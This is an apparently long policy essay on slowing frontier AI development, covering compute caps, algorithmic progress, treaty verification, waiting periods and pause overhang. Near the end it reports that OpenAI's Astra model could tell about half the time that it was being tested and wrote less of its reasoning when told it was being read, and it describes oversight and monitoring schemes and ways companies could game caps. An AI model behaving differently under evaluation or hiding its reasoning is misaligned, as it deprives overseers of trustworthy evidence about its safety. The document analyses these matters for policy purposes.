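Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready various monitoring methods are. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that the method needs significant work, and "low" that it has no working prototype. The ratings do not cover whether a method would be politically acceptable.

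| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where new chips go | Records from manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Which chips a data centre holds | Periodic inspections | High |
| Where a chip is now | Location features built into the chip | Low |
| What a chip is computing | Monitoring features built into the chip | Low |
| Whether key researchers have joined a secret project | Tracking where they are and whom they work for | High |
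| What researchers are working on | Monitoring their computers and activities | Medium |

The ratings are highest for finding chips and people, and generally lower for finding out what they are doing. This matters because most research takes place in experiments much smaller than the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments and other research, not to final training runs. A law that covered only large runs would not have applied to most of that activity.

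Some useful experiments need so little compute that no satellite or electricity meter could detect them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute several major advances in language models had saved. Among other comparisons, it tested the transformer, the design behind today's models, against the older type of network that the transformer replaced. The experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations each, which one H100 chip could perform in about 17 minutes.

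Regulators can control the large-scale use of an idea far more easily than its discovery or spread. Once an experiment succeeds, the method may be short enough to explain in one conversation. An inspector can learn that a researcher has changed companies, but not what the researcher remembers.

### How a compute threshold works

Most proposed controls rely on compute for this reason. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of pieces of text used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

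An inspector can check a developer's figure without seeing the model. If a company has 10,000 chips and each can perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The company can't have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips in that time. But it could have done many smaller runs, so the law has to specify when a series of runs counts as one.

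The amount of compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and algorithmic progress makes it a worse guide every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, a fixed cap loses a factor of ten in

t = 1 / log₁₀ k years.

If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then after about 2.1 years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would once have needed ten times the permitted compute.

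Until recently, most estimates of algorithmic progress were near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: a halving of the necessary compute every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, and an academic estimate of about threefold. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI article that expresses its author's views and not the organisation's, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

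| Estimate of yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a fixed cap to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the range in Epoch AI's article) | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (best guess in Epoch AI's article) | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of the same range) | 7 months |

A few estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines training compute with scores on an index of AI capabilities. At the rate it estimates, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall tenfold in under seven months, and a fixed cap on compute would weaken by the same factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. The pairs suggest that the compute needed falls between twofold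 and 400-fold each year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

The uncertainty is large because companies rarely publish their training compute and AI tests quickly become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. In one relatively clear example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the older GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Their scores imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls between twofold and fivefold a year. Tenfold is a reasonable central estimate, but it is too uncertain to write into a statute as fact.

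If progress continued at tenfold a year, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10¹⁸ in six years to keep pace. One chip can perform 10¹⁸ operations in 17 minutes. Progress may well slow before then, but even a smaller reduction would soon bring universities and hobbyists under the cap.

The erosion of a computing threshold is less serious when the threshold only identifies which companies have to publish plans or admit auditors. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations still covers the leading developers because they keep training larger models. It would miss a company that reached the same capabilities later with less computation, so a legislature might add a second test based on what a model can do.

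### Do better methods need bigger computers?

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin* found that the most important advances saved a greater proportion in larger runs. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than its predecessor in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶.

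*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why the size of training runs matters for regulation. The measurements imply that methods became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only about 155-fold, and the compute needed for a given result would have halved every 13 months instead of every seven.

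At the slower rate, a cap would take about 3.6 years to become ten times weaker. Forethought argues that a cap on training would stay effective for longer than the usual threefold figure implies, and that a government that imposed one would have less need to ban research into algorithms. That weakens the case for the research restrictions in the MIRI treaty, which assumes a threefold fall each year.

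The finding is less helpful to anyone who wants to let compute grow while holding back ideas, because larger computers make good methods more valuable and easier to recognise. In Forethought's example, even a badly built transformer would beat the older type of network so clearly on today's computers that somebody would soon notice.

However, the results at frontier scale are an extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusions extend to 10²³, 100,000 times as many. The results also cover only pretraining. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better at larger scales too, but knows of no conclusive evidence.

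Better training data may explain much of the recent progress instead. Developers can get good data through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A cap on training would not stop people from distilling models that already existed.

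But distillation is mainly a way to catch up, since the small model learns from one that can already do the task. If a worldwide cap stopped everyone from training larger models, developers under the cap would eventually run out of better models to copy. A cap would probably be better at stopping developers from going beyond today's frontier than at stopping others from reaching it. That would help prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would not help keep existing capabilities away from criminals.

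### Evaluators inside the company

People inside a company can see much of what a satellite can't. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to have embedded audit teams, which would assess models' capabilities and check that the company follows the rules. They compare these teams to the compliance monitors inside financial firms, and rate the idea's readiness as medium.

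Stationing evaluators at a company permanently helps because a forbidden project usually lasts longer than an inspector's visit. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a week, five of which belong to a forbidden project, and the evaluators examine 20 at random each week. They have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five in the first week, 64 percent within ten weeks and over 99 percent within a year. If they recognise a forbidden experiment only half the time, they still have about a 93 percent chance of catching the project within a year.

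The calculation assumes that the evaluators can choose from all the company's experiments. But companies restrict access to sensitive projects even among their own staff, to protect trade secrets and to keep spies from stealing model weights. An evaluator with only an employee's access, as Amodei proposes, might never learn of such a project. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, even the managers handling a security problem did not know about the agents' message board.

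Government secrecy is another barrier. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that on 1 May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. An evaluator without a security clearance could not evaluate a model on those networks. The agreements cover the use of AI, not research, but they make it more likely that some future research will also be classified.

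Evaluators also have too much to read when thousands of AI agents do research at once. Barnett and colleagues suggest using other AI systems as auditors, which could look for prohibited work without showing a company's secrets to a person. They rate the method's readiness as low, and both the company and the government would need a reason to trust the auditing system.

A law could remove some of these limits by letting evaluators pick what they examine, talk privately to staff and report to a regulator without the company's permission. It should also stop companies from choosing or dismissing their own evaluators. Such a law can't ensure that evaluators recognise an important new idea, but chip records and people on site would together make a large secret project hard to sustain.

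### Would the research simply move?

Scherer expected companies to move their AI development elsewhere if a country's rules became too intrusive, because the work cost little and took up little space. For the same reason, he thought a law in a single American state would have little effect on AI as a whole. California is a partial exception, because several of the leading companies have their headquarters there.

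Moving frontier research is now much harder. Nobody can quickly move a data centre like Colossus 2 abroad, and the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks will not reach their full planned size until 2027 or 2028. Building a comparable data centre elsewhere to escape American law would probably take a company years.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, so they could in principle move their research abroad quickly by renting chips there and sending their models over the internet. But they rent mostly from American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Congress could forbid those companies from renting out chips for prohibited research anywhere in the world, and could apply the same rule to American AI companies' foreign offices.

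Small experiments could move abroad much more easily than large training runs, since a researcher needs only a few chips and a country without restrictions. Relocation is therefore a greater threat to rules on ideas than to rules on large training runs. If other countries already have capable companies, nobody needs to move, because researchers there can carry on while the Americans stop.

China is the main such country. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only China joined the pause, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

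America's lead in hardware looks much larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, but the comparison suggests that Chinese developers do well with limited compute. If American frontier research paused, they might catch up quickly by learning from American models, then find it much harder to go further, especially if the best methods depend on scale.

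### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government has refused to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of 14 September 2026 in which President Trump said that reining in AI takes only a smart president. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Common Dreams. He said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

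In the same speech, Trump announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he didn't know superintelligence had a specific meaning. His remarks are therefore better evidence that he opposes limits on AI in general than that he has a considered plan to build machines that surpass people.

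Chinese officials have spoken more favorably about international rules. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. But neither step limits anyone's research. As a G20 member, China also endorsed the September 2026 principles, which advise against creating new AI regulators. China may refuse to let foreigners inspect its laboratories even if it is not yet racing to superintelligence.

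The Fudan University analysis, an academic rather than official view, casts doubt on a verified pause. It argues that companies can train AI secretly in private data centres, that outsiders can hardly detect improvements in algorithms, and that no pause could cover the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups in the field. It also suggests that Anthropic had a commercial motive for calling for the option of a pause, because the company had filed confidentially for its stock market listing three days earlier.

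Some of these objections closely resemble McGinnis's and have the same weakness. Thousands of groups may work on AI, but very few have the chips for a frontier training run. Fudan's point about algorithms is much stronger.

Fudan also objects that AI may change too quickly for a treaty to keep up. Anthropic had pointed to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. But missiles changed slowly, while AI companies now update their models every few weeks or months. By the time diplomats had agreed on which capabilities to limit, companies might have passed them. Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by limiting chips and compute instead of particular models, although better methods would then let companies build more capable models within the same limits.

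### How inspectors could verify a treaty

The most detailed proposal, from Scher and colleagues, starts with chips. Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence work and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to track, because only a few companies make them. Owners would then have to move any large group of chips into monitored facilities.

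Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips will eventually do this automatically. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the data centres.

Inspectors could find nearly all the chips and still miss enough to break the treaty's limit. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of that number, the missing 61,000 could be used to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in about six months. A training run on those chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under five hours.

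To use the missing chips, however, anyone cheating would have to gather them in one place or link them across several sites, supply them with roughly 50 megawatts and keep the staff quiet. Sellers might notice missing deliveries, and neighbours might notice the power lines. Any one form of monitoring can fail, but a secret project would have to evade all of them for months.

Regulating research would require more intrusive methods. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. They also want governments to draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, and would extend the rules to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues list still stronger options, such as tracking key researchers' movements and monitoring their computers.

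Such powers would be dangerous in any country, especially a dictatorship, where the government could use them against scientists it disliked. They would also expose commercial and military secrets to a rival. Even then, they could not rule out cheating, because a scientist who worked out a better algorithm on paper would leave inspectors almost nothing to find. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty, though that treaty had no inspections.

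A simpler treaty could halt the production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues note that a few dozen advanced factories make them, and that rivals could use satellite images and electricity readings to check whether a factory had shut down. Neither country would have to admit inspectors to its laboratories. But developers could keep using the millions of existing chips, with ever better methods. The treaty would be easy to verify mainly because it would stop production of all new AI chips, which would also deprive hospitals, banks and everyone else of them.

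Scherer thought a comprehensive AI treaty was unlikely unless countries already had their own regulations or strongly agreed that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Some countries now have rules, but there is no such agreement. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might help monitor arms control, but governments would need a treaty most before they had AI they could trust to do this.

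### Does racing without rules buy security?

Many opponents of regulation conclude that if a treaty is unachievable, the United States should drop its own restrictions and develop AI faster. McGinnis argued in 2010 that if America gave up AI, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the modern form of this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that being ahead makes a country safer.

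Abiri rejects all three. He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gains only a brief lead. He says good rules can help companies by making their obligations clear, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. He also argues that a country that removes its safeguards becomes more vulnerable to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control, even if it keeps its lead.

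His argument about the cost of rules works better for safety plans and audits than for controls on research. Environmental standards pushed carmakers towards a different kind of car, but a waiting period or a cap on compute is meant to slow the work. The spread of capabilities also supports the case against a pause, because a country whose lead lasts only months can lose it by pausing for months.

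The third assumption is the weakest, for reasons Rendall and colleagues set out. The United States might lose the race. Even if the United States were winning, China might fear a decisive American advantage and act before it arrived. Governments can count missiles much more reliably than they can measure AI, so each side might also enter a war believing it was ahead. And winning the race would not protect anyone if the winner lost control of its system.

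A country that restrains itself can still lose ground to its rivals. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and produce a new generation of models every six months. If they had to wait 90 days before using each generation to help build the next, each wait would delay them by at most three months. If Chinese companies kept up their own pace, the American lead could disappear after two generations, though it would last longer if the Chinese companies relied on copying American models.

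## How much time could restrictions buy?

How long a 90-day wait would actually delay a company depends on how often new generations of models arrive and how much research continues during the wait. Until the autumn of 2026, nobody outside the companies had good information about either.

### How fast is the research already going?

From mid-August to late October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic combines scores from many tests into one index of capability, and the team compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on that index before and since October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent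 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At the earlier rate, one year of Anthropic's recent progress would have taken about two years.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval. METR thinks the figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica reports that other analyses of the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

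METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people answered casually and individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

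Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave legislators to choose the length of a waiting period without the data they would need.

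Public information had also understated the acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August did so, according to KSL. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of models Anthropic had not released.

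### A simple model of a waiting period

Suppose a company takes G months to develop each generation of models and must then wait W months before using the new model to develop the next. If all research stopped during the wait, each cycle would take G + W months, and progress would run at

G / (G + W)

of its former speed. The table shows the slowdown this implies, counting 30 days to the month.

| Time to develop a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
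|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 1 month | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

A fixed waiting period in each development cycle would slow progress proportionally more as self-improvement shortened the cycles. A wait as long as the development time would halve the pace of progress, which would cancel the doubling METR found.

The wait also limits how far the loop can accelerate. If one generation took four months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, twelve generations would take about 15 and a half months, and any number of generations would take less than 16. Eleven waits of 14 days between those twelve generations would add five months, and eleven waits of 90 days would add 2.7 years. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four generations a year, however good its AI became. Amodei compares the rule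 to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

Anthropic may already be closer to the table's bottom row than to its top row. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, roughly one to two months apart. If each counted as a generation and took 45 days, a 14-day wait would slow progress by 24 percent by this calculation. But some may have been minor updates, which a rule limited to significant advances would not cover.

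### Why the real delay would be shorter

Research doesn't stop during a waiting period. People keep working, small experiments continue, and the previous model is still available. If research with the previous model runs at a fraction f of the speed possible with the new one, the pace becomes

G / (G + (1 − f)W),

provided that the wait ends before the next generation is ready. Suppose f is 80 percent. A 90-day wait in a four-month cycle then slows progress by 13 percent instead of 43, and a 14-day wait in a one-month cycle slows it by about 9 percent instead of 32. The rule has more effect when each model is a much better researcher than the last, because f is then lower.

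METR's estimates suggest a rough upper limit on how much a wait could slow research today. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then without the extra help its pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. Sending its researchers back to the AI tools of 2025 would therefore slow them by about 38 percent. A 90-day wait would leave them with models only three months out of date, so it should slow them by considerably less. The 75 percent in the table is far above the limit for now, though the limit will rise as AI does more of the work.

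More elaborate models also give modest delays. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI might automate its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest one.

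In the AI Futures Project's own calculation, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The calculation for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. All the figures are medians from very wide ranges. They broadly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both sets come from the same group's model.

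Changing one assumption in that model can matter more than any of these waits. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result that scores well on a test will be valuable in practice. In that variant, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027, a delay of 20 months without any regulation.

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that there will be a runaway loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a waiting period would gain less time than these models suggest, but there would also be less need for one.

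### Six weeks that buy two or three days

Delaying a training run may gain little time if other research continues. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, and Lifland reports a median estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group behind the estimate thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate depends on research and development continuing while pretraining is paused. A run that starts in January can use everything researchers have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have.

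Amodei called the delay "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. But if Anthropic can make up nearly all of the lost time, it mainly gives up the chance to have a newer model six weeks sooner, though it could still lose customers as a result.

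Any limit that covers only pretraining has a similar weakness. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of OpenAI's idea, in which companies would agree not to train models with better perplexity scores for at least a few months. They concluded that this would help, but less than other ways of slowing progress. Companies could also game the limit. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to words like "zero" or "citizen", so it would predict ordinary text badly and could stay within the limit while being as useful as a model that broke it.

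### Holding out until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, a far longer delay than a waiting period could provide. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open about their work, and spread power over AI among more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen wrote it with four others.

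AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following month, explains that Plan A puts international coordination before any serious domestic regulation, although it accepts that in reality it may be good to start at home. The plan involves other countries because the delay is so long. The group's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything was July 2027, about twelve and a half years before the start of 2040. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would provide only 1 to 2 percent of that time.

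Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has a similar purpose but sets no target year. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

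How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how much China learns from American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. It compares them to a cyclist riding close behind the leader to save effort. Chinese developers train on the output of American models, adopt methods that American companies have proven, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would benefit less from following them once they caught up.

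ChinaTalk concludes that American limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. This suggests the United States could impose a waiting period and stay ahead, since the estimated delays of two to five months are shorter than even the smaller gap. But even the larger gap is less than a tenth as long as Plan A's delay until 2040, so that plan cannot work without China.

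### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Critics of pauses often warn of an overhang, in which unused chips, data or ideas pile up during a pause and allow a jump in capability when it ends. The potential size of the jump depends on what the pause covers.

Suppose a two-year pause stops only large training runs. Available compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, the rate that ronbodkin and the AI Futures Project both assume. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, in line with older estimates. Multiplying the two factors gives the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts both additional chips and better use of them.

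| What continues during the two-year pause | Increase in effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chip supply and research on methods | About 71-fold |
| Research on methods only | 9-fold |
| Chip supply only | About 8-fold |
| Neither | None |

In the first case, the pause would achieve little. Once it ended, developers could train the same model they could have trained by then without a pause. They would also have skipped the intermediate models, from which people might have learned what goes wrong as AI becomes more capable. A pause that froze both chips and methods would delay development by the full two years, but it would need intrusive rules on research, which are the hardest to enforce.

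The period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 offers some evidence that AI can advance quickly when the ingredients have been stockpiled. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and that vast quantities of text were already in digital form. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. But nobody had paused AI development before that surge, the growth took years, and much of it came from newly built chips, so the episode doesn't show that a pause would lead to a sudden jump.

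There are good reasons to expect a smaller jump than 71-fold. Heninger expects that money and talent might leave the field, and methods seem to improve more slowly when training runs stop growing. ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If every step took a tenfold increase, a 71-fold increase would be slightly less than two steps.

On the other hand, customers would still want to use existing models during a pause, so companies would keep buying chips to run those models. They could switch many of those chips to training on the day the pause ended. Existing models might also become much more useful for research once people had spent years learning to work with them. Companies' pauses so far have lasted only weeks, which is too short to tell which of these effects is stronger.

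A government could reduce the danger by lifting restrictions gradually. If it let effective compute double every six months after the pause, developers would need about three years to use up a 71-fold overhang. Regulators could stop the increases if one of the intermediate models behaved badly. But to set such a limit, they would have to measure improvements in methods as well as count chips.

### What would people do with the time?

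In September, Amodei argued that having another year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock doubt that his current proposals would provide that much time. Even if the proposals did, the risk would fall only if people used the time to make AI safer.

Suppose the arrival of dangerous AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and every two years of serious safety work halves that risk. Four extra months of work would reduce it to about 8.9 percent, and two extra years would reduce it to 5 percent. A delay of any length without that work would leave the risk at 10 percent.

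Even an idle delay would have some value, because it would postpone a catastrophe. If there were a 5 percent chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people, a one-year delay would on average give them 400 million more years of life in total. In the earlier example, a year's delay led to 600,000 deaths, or 18 million lost years of life if each person would have lived another 30 years. By this reckoning even an idle year could be worthwhile, but the danger would be the same when it ended.

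Companies have used their recent pauses both well and badly. During its delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That was useful work, but the number doesn't show how serious the issues were or whether the company's models are any better aligned.

OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.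 The pause gave people time to look for problems, but nothing obliged the company to act on what they found.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) in September. He welcomed the companies' temporary changes of pace but said they needed to use the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

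Moving people and chips into safety work can achieve more than delay alone. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first define when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Once research passes that threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, so they favor measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared.

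Shifting research from capabilities to safety could greatly increase the safety work done before a dangerous model is built. For example, suppose a company devotes 10 percent of its research to safety and the rest to capabilities, and is 12 months away from such a model. If it raised the safety share to 30 percent, it would take about 15 months to reach the same model and would do nearly four times as much safety work along the way. At the original 10 percent, that much safety work would take almost four years. This assumes that capabilities researchers would be equally productive in safety work, which is optimistic.

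The timing of a delay also matters. Sixty days of waiting after a model is trained may be more useful than sixty days before, because safety researchers then have the new model to study. A delay before training does give engineers time to secure the computers that will hold the model, though.

According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, instead of until a fixed date. Companies then could not just wait for the pause to expire. But somebody would have to decide when alignment and security had improved that much, and the Astra tests suggest that evaluators may not be able to tell.

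Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If the work will take a decade, a four-month delay will directly contribute very little. Governments might get more from those months by developing ways to verify an international agreement, since an agreement could provide a delay of years rather than months.
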